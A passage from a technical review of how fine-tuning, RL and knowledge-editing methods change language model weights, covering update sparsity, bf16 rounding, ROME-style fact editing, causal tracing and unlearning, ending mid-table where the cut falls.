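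The restricted runs also ended up with almost the same weights as the full runs. Between 90% and 94% of the weights agreed to within 0.00001, and all of them to within 0.0001. The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because most weights probably never moved by as much as 0.0001 in either run. At the learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight needs roughly 200 steps in the same direction to move that far.

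Another of their findings needs more care. They report that the updates have 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank, and conclude that RL changes few weights but uses nearly all the available directions. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, points out that a random matrix scores about as high when one simply counts directions. A better measure for this purpose is stable rank, which gives more weight to strong directions:

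stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

The σs are the strengths of the update's directions, in descending order. An update with one direction of strength 10 and a hundred of strength 1 has a rank of 101 but a stable rank of 2. In Altaf's SFT run on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the count of directions was 97% of the maximum, close to the 99.6% for noise, but stable rank was 4.5 times lower than for noise. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar shape for RL, with one strong direction followed by a long, slowly declining tail. "Full rank" is therefore an accurate description, but it doesn't mean the update is spread evenly across its directions.

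### Training on the model's own kind of text

Mukherjee and colleagues tried to find which of the differences between RL and SFT affects how many weights change. Many RL methods limit how far the model may drift from its starting point, but removing these limits barely changed the share of weights left unchanged (68.8%, against 69.8% with them). The model's familiarity with the training answers seemed to matter much more.

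| Method | Training answers | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Correct answers sampled from the model | 91.2% |
| SFT | Unfamiliar | 6.8% |
| DPO | Familiar from an earlier SFT stage | 81.4% |
| DPO | Unfamiliar | 7.7% |

SFT thus changes few weights when the training data resembles the model's own output, and preference training changes many when the data is unfamiliar. Mukherjee and colleagues explain this by saying that a model needs little adjustment to produce text to which it already assigns a high probability. If they are right, a developer could predict how many weights will change from the probability the model assigns to the training data, without analyzing the model's mechanisms.

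However, the comparison isn't fully controlled, because it uses different base models and some checkpoints from other developers. The learning rate and the number of steps, which both matter a great deal, may therefore differ along with the data.

### Updates lost in rounding

The main objection is that much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually run large models in bfloat16 (bf16), a format that keeps only about eight significant binary digits. The bf16 numbers near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than about |w|/256.

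In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that in five models with up to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step of RL, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. The learning rate was 0.000003, and the optimizer typically moves a weight by about that much per step. That is enough to change the bf16 value of a weight of 0.0005, but a weight of 0.02 needs more than 20 steps in the same direction. These small steps can add up because training programs usually keep a second, more precise copy of the weights.

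RL changes fewer weights than SFT partly because developers use lower learning rates for RL, which tends to become unstable at high ones. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate in RL, and most of the sparsity in the weight changes disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity mostly disappeared when the weights were stored more precisely. Wu and colleagues found that RL also changes more weights as training continues.

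The fixed threshold of 0.00001 also introduces error, because a weight can double from 0.000001 to 0.000002 without counting as changed. With a much stricter threshold, Mukherjee and colleagues' figure for unchanged weights in one model falls from 96.0% to 71.8%. Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as changed whenever its stored bf16 value differed. By that measure, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. RL still changed fewer weights than SFT, but in some models it changed more than a small share of them.

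Both groups have replied to the objection. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) accept that rounding produces the visible sparsity, but argue that it can do so only because many updates are already close to zero, which still needs an explanation. Zhu and colleagues reply that if training pushed a weight steadily in one direction, the small steps would accumulate in the precise copy of the weights until the stored value changed. They conclude that rounding amplifies a real tendency to change some weights over others.

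The updates that rounding hides can also affect behaviour, so a list of changed bf16 values can omit changes that have a large combined effect. RL systems generally use the rounded copy of a model to generate the answers they train on. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, tested the precise and rounded copies on 64 logic puzzles. Accuracy with the precise weights rose from 17% to 84% after one training step, while the rounded copy was still at 19% after three. A jump that large in one step probably reflects a change in how the model answers more than a new skill.

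### Principal directions

Zhu and colleagues think the preference for some weights comes from the geometry of the pretrained model. They describe it with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

As in Goodfire's decomposition, each piece reads along v and writes along u. Here, though, the vs are perpendicular to one another, as are the us, and the pieces are ordered from the largest strength σ to the smallest. The directions with the largest strengths are the principal directions. If σ₁ is 10 and σ₅₀₀ is 0.1, the matrix amplifies an input along v₁ tenfold and shrinks one along v₅₀₀ to a tenth of its length.

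Their argument that RL avoids the principal directions has three steps:

1. RL reweights answers that the model already gives, and most RL methods also clip large changes. Each training step can therefore change the model's output probabilities only slightly.
2. The outputs are more sensitive to some directions in weight space than to others. If K is the largest permitted change in the outputs and λ is the sensitivity to a direction, the longest permitted step in that direction is about √(2K/λ). A direction with a sensitivity of 1 allows a step ten times as long as one with a sensitivity of 100.
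3. In a pretrained model, the outputs are most sensitive to changes along the principal directions, so RL makes most of its changes elsewhere. SFT pulls the model towards outside text and has no such limit.

The third step is the weakest. Measuring the sensitivity directly would take too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that disturbing the weights most involved in the principal directions harms reasoning. Their theorems show that a small update can't rotate the principal directions far or change their strengths much. But this is true of any sufficiently small update, so it doesn't prove that RL avoids those directions.

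A similar problem affects the measurements. They found that SFT rotated the principal directions much more than RL did in the models they compared, but they didn't match the updates for size. Altaf shows why size matters using a related measure, the effective rank of the whole weight matrix. Adding a random update of the same size as a real one left this rank almost unchanged, even in one case where the random update cut a model's accuracy on GSM8K from 60% to 5%. A stable spectrum can therefore indicate a small update, whatever its direction.

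Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest components and called the largest entries of the result the principal weights. RL changed these less often than chance would predict, and changed weights of small magnitude more often. Rounding alone could produce much of this pattern, because a smaller update is enough to move a small weight to a new bf16 value. The shortfall in changes to principal weights grew when they removed small weights from that set, but rounding is most likely to hide changes to the large weights that remained. Comparing principal weights with other weights of the same magnitude would separate the effect of rounding from a real tendency of RL to change principal weights less.

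The same problem affects the overlap between runs. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same base by RL with different data and algorithms. In the query matrix of one middle layer, the average overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. All five runs began with the same small weights, so some of the extra overlap would arise even if the gradients were unrelated.

*GCPO* (2026) provides better evidence that the principal directions matter for performance. It reports that RL avoids these directions over a whole run, but that individual steps sometimes overlap with them more than usual, and accuracy often declines afterward. Deliberately increasing the overlap lowered accuracy, and a larger increase lowered it further. This supports the idea that some directions are worse to train than others, even if rounding accounts for part of the apparent avoidance.

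### Masks chosen before training

Zhu and colleagues also tested a prediction. They used only the pretrained weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to choose which weights to train, froze the rest, and ran RL on mathematics. If RL works away from the principal directions, training only the principal weights should do worst. Their favoured mask trains every weight that is non-principal or small in magnitude. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematical benchmarks, in per cent. The share of weights trained excludes the embedding and output layers.

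| Weights trained | Share trained | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small magnitude | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small (favoured) | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights did worst, as predicted, and training with the favoured mask almost matched full training after 500 steps. The favoured mask also came closest to full training in how quickly the model's outputs moved away from the original's.

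The margins are small, however. After 500 steps, the favoured mask led the random one by 1.5 points. Nearly all of that lead came from AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where the favoured mask scored 40.3% and the random one 34.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the two masks were within half a point. After 320 steps, the small-magnitude mask scored higher than the favoured one while training fewer weights. Zhu and colleagues also have no random mask covering 50% of the weights, so it isn't clear whether the principal weights are unusually bad or the non-principal ones unusually good.

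The favoured mask also trains about three-quarters of the weights, so it can succeed fairly easily. Adewuyi and colleagues matched full RL by training a random 1% of the weights in models of similar size. A prediction based on principal directions would be much more informative if it could identify a 1% subset that fails to match full RL.

### Changing the optimizer

If the training method decides which weights move, changing the optimizer should alter the changed set even when the task stays the same. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this in their 2026 paper by comparing AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Leaving out some details, the two rules are:

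SGD step = η · g

AdamW step = η · m / √v

Here η is the learning rate, g is a weight's current gradient, m is a running average of its gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. If one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another has a steady 0.001, SGD moves the first 1,000 times as far. AdamW moves both by the same amount, because m/√v is 1 in each case. AdamW therefore enlarges many small updates that rounding would otherwise erase.

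In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RL on the same mathematics problems using either AdamW or SGD. AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights, while SGD changed about 0.01%. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was almost the same, at 55.6% with AdamW and 55.8% with SGD. When the models could write longer answers, it was 69.5% and 70.0%. SGD's update was also concentrated in fewer directions, with 26% of them accounting for 99% of its squared size, compared with 88% for AdamW. Results for the share of weights changed were similar on coding tasks and with a smaller model.

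This result is the clearest evidence for the fourth view, because the model, task and reward were the same, but the set of changed weights shrank several hundredfold. A map of the original model's mechanisms would be identical in both cases, so the map alone can't predict both sets. The result also shows that most of the weights AdamW changed didn't need to change for the model to improve that much.

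SGD's success may be specific to RL, since it usually trains transformers poorly in supervised learning. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that giving each weight its own step size matters more in SFT. They found that √v, which Adam uses to scale each weight's step, varied about 22 times as much between weights in SFT as in RL at the same point in training.

### Changed weights and learned behaviour

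The training objective also shapes the update. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) measured the angle between the main directions in which different methods changed a model's attention matrices. The angle is 0° for updates in the same direction and near 90° for unrelated ones. Ordinary SFT and SFT on filtered answers were 6.7° apart in the typical matrix. SFT and DPO were 54.6° apart, and the least similar of their top ten directions were perpendicular.

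Altaf trained a small model with DPO on real preferences, then on the same data with half of the preference labels swapped at random. The swapped data taught the model nothing about which answers people prefer, yet the two updates had the same shape and used the same directions. This was only one model with fairly weak preference training, so the differences that matter may be too fine for these measures to detect. But if an update looks the same even when there is nothing to learn, its general shape can't explain what the model learned.

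A list of changed weights likewise doesn't show what any of them contributes to the answer. Nor does it identify a necessary set, since Adewuyi and colleagues' random masks also worked. The list is also available only after training. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using a DPO run to find weights for an RL run that needs more compute. But in their comparison, the weights that DPO changed included only a third of those that PRIME changed.

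Some methods need less of the training run. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) describes work that predicts the strongest direction of an RL update from early checkpoints. Like Chen and colleagues' trial run, this method uses information from training, but it requires no circuit.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that we can learn little about individual weights from a model's mechanism. They rotated the value and output matrices in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base so that the rotations cancelled out, and in one of those layers they also shuffled the order of the heads. The model's outputs stayed exactly the same. They then trained the model with RL and compared which weights changed with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the altered layers but stayed high in the others.

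Zhu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the model's geometry steers RL. But some loss of overlap was inevitable, because rotating a matrix rewrites its principal directions in different coordinates without changing their strengths, and shuffling the heads moves their weights to new positions. The experiment is more informative about the limits of mechanistic prediction. Each head did the same job before and after the intervention, yet training changed different entries of its matrices. To predict which entries would change, someone who knew exactly what every head did would still need to know the coordinates in which the model stored its weights.

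## Does knowing where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

Correcting a single fact is about the smallest change anyone makes to a model, and it is the first case on which the four views clearly differ. On the first view, an edit should work best in the components that already recall the fact. On the second, an edit should work just as well in many other places. On the third, a map made beforehand should be more useful for facts than for skills, because the circuits for facts move less. The fourth view is about the set of changed weights, so it implies little about where to edit a fact.

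### A memory made of keys and values

Most methods for editing facts build on the idea that an MLP layer is a memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes this memory neuron by neuron. Each neuron has a key, its row of W_up, and a value, its column of W_down. The better the input matches the key, the more of the value the layer adds to the residual stream.

For ROME, Meng and colleagues use a coarser version of this idea. They treat the whole matrix W_down, written W below, as one memory. A key k is the full list of neuron activations at one token, and its value v is the vector the matrix returns, so Wk ≈ v for every stored pair. All the pairs share the same weights, so changing one pair can easily damage the others.

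ROME edits a fact in three steps. Take the change from "The Space Needle is in Seattle" to "The Space Needle is in Paris":

1. Find the key. Run the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name.
2. Find the value. With the weights frozen, use gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
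3. Change W so that it maps this key to this value and disturbs the other pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let K be the matrix whose columns are the stored keys, V the matrix of their values, and C = KKᵀ. If pretraining has made the total squared error of WK − V as small as it can be, then WC = VKᵀ. The new matrix W′ should minimize the same error, but with the added condition W′k = v. The standard method for such a condition (Lagrange multipliers) adds one term, with an unknown vector Λ:

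W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and therefore

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition W′k = v then fixes the unknown vector:

Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The numerator is the gap between the value we want and the value the layer currently returns. The factor C⁻¹ turns the update away from directions that many other keys use. Nobody can list the keys a model has stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the model's activations on Wikipedia text.

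Suppose keys and values have two dimensions, and the first number of a value pushes the answer towards "Seattle" and the second towards "Paris". The layer has stored five other Seattle landmarks, all with the value (1, 0). Four have the key (1, 0) and one has the key (0, 1). Then W has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and C has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), for which W returns (2, 0), or "Seattle". We want W to return (0, 2), or "Paris", instead.

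v − Wk = (−2, 2)

C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1)

kᵀC⁻¹k = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

Λ = (−1.6, 1.6)

The update has the rows (−0.4, −1.6) and (0.4, 1.6), so W′ has the rows (0.6, −0.6) and (0.4, 1.6). The Space Needle now gives (0, 2), as intended. The four landmarks with the common key give (0.6, 0.4) and are still assigned to Seattle, but the fifth gives (−0.6, 1.6) and is now assigned to Paris. If we had ignored C and spread the change evenly over both directions, all five would have been assigned to Paris. ROME limits the damage to other facts but can't avoid it when keys overlap.

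Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts from CounterFact, a dataset they built. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For neighbouring subjects, the correct answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the original prompt, but only 40.4% on neighbouring subjects.

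They then applied ROME at every layer and averaged the results. Edits generalized best around layer 18, among the middle layers where causal tracing had found the largest effects, which they took as confirmation that they knew where facts are stored. But they also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing can identify the right range of layers without showing which layer suits a particular fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) relied on the range in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which extended ROME to thousands of facts. Their method, MEMIT, calculates the total change each fact needs and divides it roughly equally among the MLP layers in the range (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters).

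### Tracing and editing, one fact at a time

Editing results averaged over a thousand facts can match tracing even if tracing is useless for choosing where to edit each one. Hase and colleagues therefore compared the two fact by fact, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J answers correctly. Many had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, ROME at layer 6 should work better on facts that trace to layer 6 than on facts that trace to layer 18.

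They measured success by how much of the possible gain in probability the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (new probability − old probability) / (1 − old probability)

An edit that raises "Paris" from 2% to 90% scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. The tracing effect was the share of the right answer's lost probability that came back when five adjacent MLP outputs were restored. Both numbers were available for every fact at nine of GPT-J's 28 layers.

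At layer 6, the correlation was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces there were slightly harder to edit. At most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression over all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. "Choice of layer" therefore probably means little more than avoiding layer 28, and tracing had hardly any variation left to explain. Scores on rephrased prompts are a better test because they vary more. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variance, and adding tracing raised that to 30.3%, a gain too small to be useful for choosing a layer.

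In 74 of the 652 facts, the tracing effect was concentrated in a few layers. Tracing did no better on these, raising the explained variance from 92.7% to 92.9%, so the problem isn't simply that facts are spread across every layer. Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with the zsRE questions, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

### Making the edit resemble the trace

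Writing in a false answer may be the wrong test, because tracing measures how the model recovers a true one. Hase and colleagues devised four other editing problems and repeated the comparison with each. Their example prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which the model completes with "Spain". The last two columns show how much more of the variance, in percentage points, is explained by adding tracing to the choice of layer.

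| Problem | What the edit has to do | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original) | Raise "Sweden" | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Raise the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Fact Erasure | Lower "Spain" | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Fact Amplification | Raise "Spain" | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Raise "Spain" while noise hides the subject | 0.3 | 3.2 |

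The most surprising result is for Fact Erasure, where tracing did not help identify where to edit. Even someone who accepts that a new fact can be stored anywhere might expect an old one to be easiest to delete where it is stored.

Only Fact Forcing partly restored the link, and only with fine-tuning. It has the same target as Fact Amplification, so the difference must come from the noise. The noise probably matters because it makes Fact Forcing nearly the same task as tracing. In both, the input no longer identifies the university, and something inserted at one layer has to make up for it. If restoring the correct activation at a layer brings "Spain" back, then training that layer to write similar information should work too. But there is little practical need for a model to answer correctly when its input is noise, and even in Fact Forcing, the choice of layer explained far more of the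 variance (63.4%) than the tracing results did.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that an edit in one layer can override what earlier or later layers contribute. They find this puzzling, because a transformer's layers depend on their inputs and can't be swapped freely. Meng and colleagues supported their conjecture about interchangeable layers with the opposite claim, that changing the order of layers makes little difference. Both papers cite the same 2021 study of the language model BERT. Both claims could be right if only neighbouring layers are roughly interchangeable.

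Tracing was still useful for choosing which token to edit at. It highlighted the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that nobody had checked it fact by fact.

### Is tracing just too noisy?

Unreliable tracing might account for the weak correlation, because a measurement that changes from one run to the next can't predict anything. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. For the Eiffel Tower's location, tracing pointed to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. For the Space Needle, the layer changed from 18 to 14. These are only two facts, but such variation is a problem for an editor, who has to pick one set of weights and wants the new answer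 to hold for every wording.

Some of this movement may occur because many layers have similar effects. *Moir* (2026), which still uses tracing to choose where to edit, found that the peak effect in Qwen3-8B moves from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. Every layer from 8 to 17 had a large effect in the tuned model, so the exact position of the peak may mean little.

Noise can't be the whole explanation, because tracing can fail to show where to edit even when other methods agree with it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that write by filling in blanks across a text instead of adding one word at a time. In both models, tracing, knocking out MLPs and a gradient-based method all pointed to the same layers. In one model, LLaDA, the layers with strong traces were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98). In the other, Dream, the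 correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well in later layers where the traces had faded. These correlations compare layers, not individual facts, so they don't contradict Hase and colleagues' result. They suggest that how well tracing predicts the best layers to edit varies between models, and that the user can't tell how well it works in a given model without trying the edits.

Using tracing to choose which layers to edit can bring only a modest benefit. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares this method with editing the last three layers of Gemma 3, a model that handles images as well as text. Edits succeeded 95.2% of the time with tracing and 94.8% with the last three layers. Tracing scored higher on a stricter test of generalization (75.0% against 70.9%), but lower on the matching test of whether the edit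 left closely related knowledge alone (17.4% against 19.8%).

### One hundred and sixty places to put a fact

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran the widest search so far for places to edit, without using tracing. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, they first examined why ordinary fine-tuning had such a bad reputation for editing facts. They found that earlier studies had trained on each fact until the model learned it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Going through the whole list repeatedly, as in normal training, raised one fine-tuning method's success on LLaMA-3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7%. Some of the advantage that researchers had credited to locating facts may therefore have come from comparing against badly run fine-tuning.

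They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B at 160 different locations, one at a time. For each of the 32 layers, they trained the whole layer, its attention block, its MLP, W_up alone or W_down alone, always on the same 1,000 facts. Fine-tuning succeeded almost perfectly at nearly every location, including the attention blocks, which aren't where facts are stored in the key-value picture. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B behaved the same way.

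The locations differed on other measures. Edits carried over to rephrased questions best when made in early layers (roughly 3 to 8), less well in the middle layers, and somewhat better again around layers 20 to 25. Training a whole layer or MLP helped edits carry over to rephrased questions, while training a single MLP matrix did less damage to general abilities, especially in later layers. Yang and colleagues prioritized general abilities and chose W_down in layer 22 for LLaMA-3-8B, W_down in layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B, and all of layer 23 for Mistral-7B.

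For sufficient sets, the sweep strongly supports the second view. It also shows that the best layers to edit depend on the developer's priorities, since a developer who cared most about rephrased questions would have chosen earlier layers. A map of where the model recalls a fact can't determine which goal to prioritise, although a good enough map might predict the trade-off.

Success on the training prompt is also a very weak standard. In a later test with 3,000 CounterFact edits, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer 99.7% of the time on the original prompts, but only 11.8% of the time when irrelevant text came before the question. Such prompts are unusually hard, and Yang and colleagues report large gains from training on more varied prompts. Still, it is odd to say that a model has learned a fact if adding an unrelated sentence stops it from giving the new answer.

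The researchers found the best locations by trying all of them, not by predicting them. They came closest to predicting with larger Qwen2.5 models, where trying every location would have taken too much computation. For these, they used either the same layer number as in the 7-billion-parameter model or the same relative depth. Both rules gave at least 98.6% success in models with up to 72 billion parameters. But when almost any location works, a high success rate is only weak evidence that a rule can predict where to edit.

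### Edits that come undone

If a direct question is too easy a test of an edit, a developer can try to bring the old answer back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* by placing short texts before the question. In their example, an edit changes the model's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name, but when "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, it goes back to Biden.

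The prefix was a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, or a question containing it. All four methods in the table below had a 100% success rate on the plain prompts. AlphaEdit, a later relative of MEMIT, restricts its updates to directions that should leave other stored knowledge unchanged. The table gives the percentage of cases in which LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer.

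| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These rates overstate how often a typical edit fails, because Xie and colleagues built the test from cases that had already shown the problem. But they do show that a single sentence can reverse an edit that scores perfectly on ordinary tests.

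To find the cause, Xie and colleagues patched activations from the run with the prefix into the run without it. In early layers, the prefix weakened the new answer at the subject's last token. In later layers, certain attention heads added the old answer to the residual stream at the end of the prompt. Switching off these heads in a ROME-edited model cut the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised the new answer's only from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads therefore explain only part of the reversal.

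The old fact may also be stored in the later attention layers, which ROME did not edit. If so, an edit that survives the prefixes might need to change those layers too, and changing W_down in one early layer would be enough only for prompts without them. Xie and colleagues suggest modifying the later attention layers as a possible remedy. But the prefixes nearly always contain the old answer, so the attention heads may just be copying a name from the prompt. Repeating the test with a prefix about a third person would help, because heads that only copy should then promote that person's name.

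### Looking at the model after the edit

Another response to the failure of tracing is to study the edited model instead of the original. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, measured how much each attention and MLP block contributes to an answer, before and after an edit:

contribution = log probability of the answer with the block's output added − log probability without it

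One study compared ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. It calculated the probability of each answer at each layer by converting the residual stream there directly into a prediction. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, successful edits showed a similar pattern whichever method produced them. Attention blocks in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP blocks together suppressed the old one.

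In LLaMA-2-7B, ROME changed an MLP matrix in layer 5, but the new answer got most of its support from attention blocks in later layers. This fits Meng and colleagues' account of how an unedited model recalls facts, in which MLPs retrieve the fact at the subject's last token and later attention carries it to the end of the prompt. An edit's clearest effect can therefore appear several layers away from the weights that were changed.

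Even in-context editing, which changes no weights, produces a similar pattern, so the pattern can't show which weights an editor changed, let alone which ones it had to change.

Cao and colleagues used the pattern to shift the model's activations towards the new answer while it ran, without altering its weights. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, shifting the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 changed the answer in 98% of 120 cases, compared with 18% for layers 0 to 25. Shifting the MLP outputs in layers 15 to 40 changed it in only 3%, even though ROME succeeds every time by changing the MLP in layer 17. The two methods work at different tokens. ROME acts where the model reads the subject's name, while Cao and colleagues learned their shifts from the end of the prompt, by which point the lookup is over. A good place to shift activations can therefore be a bad place to edit weights, and vice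 versa.

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. It edits a fact first, then looks for the internal features whose role in the answer has changed, and takes these to carry the fact. Across 24 edits, these features represented knowledge related to the new answer, not just its name. This may be a good way to find out how a model represents a fact, but it can't guide editing because the edit has to be made first.

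### What the failure of tracing rules out

People who still expect localization to help can reasonably argue that tracing shows where information passes through the model, not which weights store it. Suppose the MLP in layer 3 adds the Space Needle's location, Seattle, to the residual stream, and the MLP in layer 8 amplifies it. Restoring layer 8's output brings "Seattle" back, so layer 8 gets a high score, though its weights may contain nothing about the Space Needle. Hase and colleagues themselves think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point.

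The defence applies to kinds of localization other than tracing, such as searching for the components that look up a fact, which some methods for removing knowledge use. It doesn't cover the methods that performed like tracing, such as setting activations to zero or, in Dream, knocking out MLPs. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) instead chooses the layer to edit from the gradients for both the old answer and the new one. The gradient for the new answer contains information about the change the developer wants, which a trace of the old fact doesn't.

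It is also unclear whether the result extends beyond simple statements of fact. Ramnauth and Scassellati point out that research on editing concentrates on these because they are the easiest to test. A fact such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle" has one subject and one short answer, so an edit only has to make one token more likely in a narrow set of contexts. Almost any layer may be able to make that kind of change.

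Two readings of the evidence remain. Either the true location of a fact doesn't matter much, because a model can override it from almost anywhere, or it does matter and tracing fails to find it. Wang and Veitch's result with random attention heads favours the first reading, but they too had no independent knowledge of where the behaviour was. To separate the readings, experimenters need to know the true location because they put the fact there themselves, which is what oracle localization means. The experiment could go like this:

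1. Make several copies of a model and teach each one the same few hundred invented facts, training only one MLP matrix per copy (say in layer 5, 15 or 25) and freezing everything else.
2. Run tracing and other localization methods on each copy, and record whether they find the matrix that was trained.
3. Rewrite the facts by training that matrix, then repeat from the same starting point with an equally large matrix in every other layer, tuning the learning rate separately each time.
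4. Compare the edits on rephrased prompts, neighbouring facts, prefixes that mention the old answer, and further training on unrelated text.

If the true location has no advantage on any of these measures, the first reading is right, and knowing exactly where a fact is stored wouldn't help. If it has a clear advantage but tracing identifies a different location, the problem is the tracing method, and it is worth looking for better ones. If it has an advantage and tracing finds it, the most likely explanation for Hase and colleagues' result is that pretraining, which adjusts all the layers at once, doesn't store each fact in one place.

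The answer might also differ between rewriting a fact and deleting it. In this experiment, a perfect deletion exists at the true location, because putting the old matrix back returns the model to exactly what it was, but training might not find this deletion. A perfect rewrite isn't guaranteed to exist at any location in the network.

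## Does training the right weights make the removal of knowledge more lasting?

An edit to a fact succeeds if the model gives the new answer, but a developer who wants to remove someone's phone number from a model wants it gone from the weights, not just missing from the answers. Hase and colleagues measured edited models' answers, so their result leaves open whether it matters for removal which weights are changed. Chen and colleagues' unlearning tests on biology and induction don't settle this either, because they compared models immediately after training.

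Most unlearning methods train a model away from its old answers on a forget set while preserving its behaviour on a retain set. Some methods first use a map of the model to decide which weights to train. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds one circuit for each set and uses a logic solver to sort the neurons. It then trains neurons that matter only for the forget set on the forgetting goal alone, and neurons that matter for both sets on both goals at once.

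The usual test of removal is relearning, which means training the model a little more and seeing whether the knowledge returns. But if the extra training contains the removed facts, any model could learn them again. A better test trains the model on half of the forget set and tests it on the other half. Suppose a model has unlearned which sports 64 athletes play, and is then trained on the right answers for 32 of them. If it also does well on the other 32, the information was probably still in the weights.

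### Looking a fact up and getting it out

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) argue that causal tracing fails because it finds the wrong part of the mechanism. Like Meng and colleagues, they divide recall into a lookup stage, in which MLPs retrieve a fact such as an athlete's sport, and a later extraction stage, which turns it into an answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching tend to favour the extraction stage because they score components by their effect on the output. Training that stage may block one form of answer but leave the sport in the residual stream, where other components can still use it.

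To find the lookup stage for athletes, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict the sport from each layer's activations. They chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such probes, so they patched twice, first to find the components that affect the answer directly and then to find the MLPs that affect it through those components.

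They trained each set of components with the rest of the model frozen, and gave the lookup, tracing and random sets the same number of weights. The table shows the results of trying to remove the model's knowledge of every basketball player's sport. The first two columns give the percentage of questions about these players that the model still answered correctly. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge.

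| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
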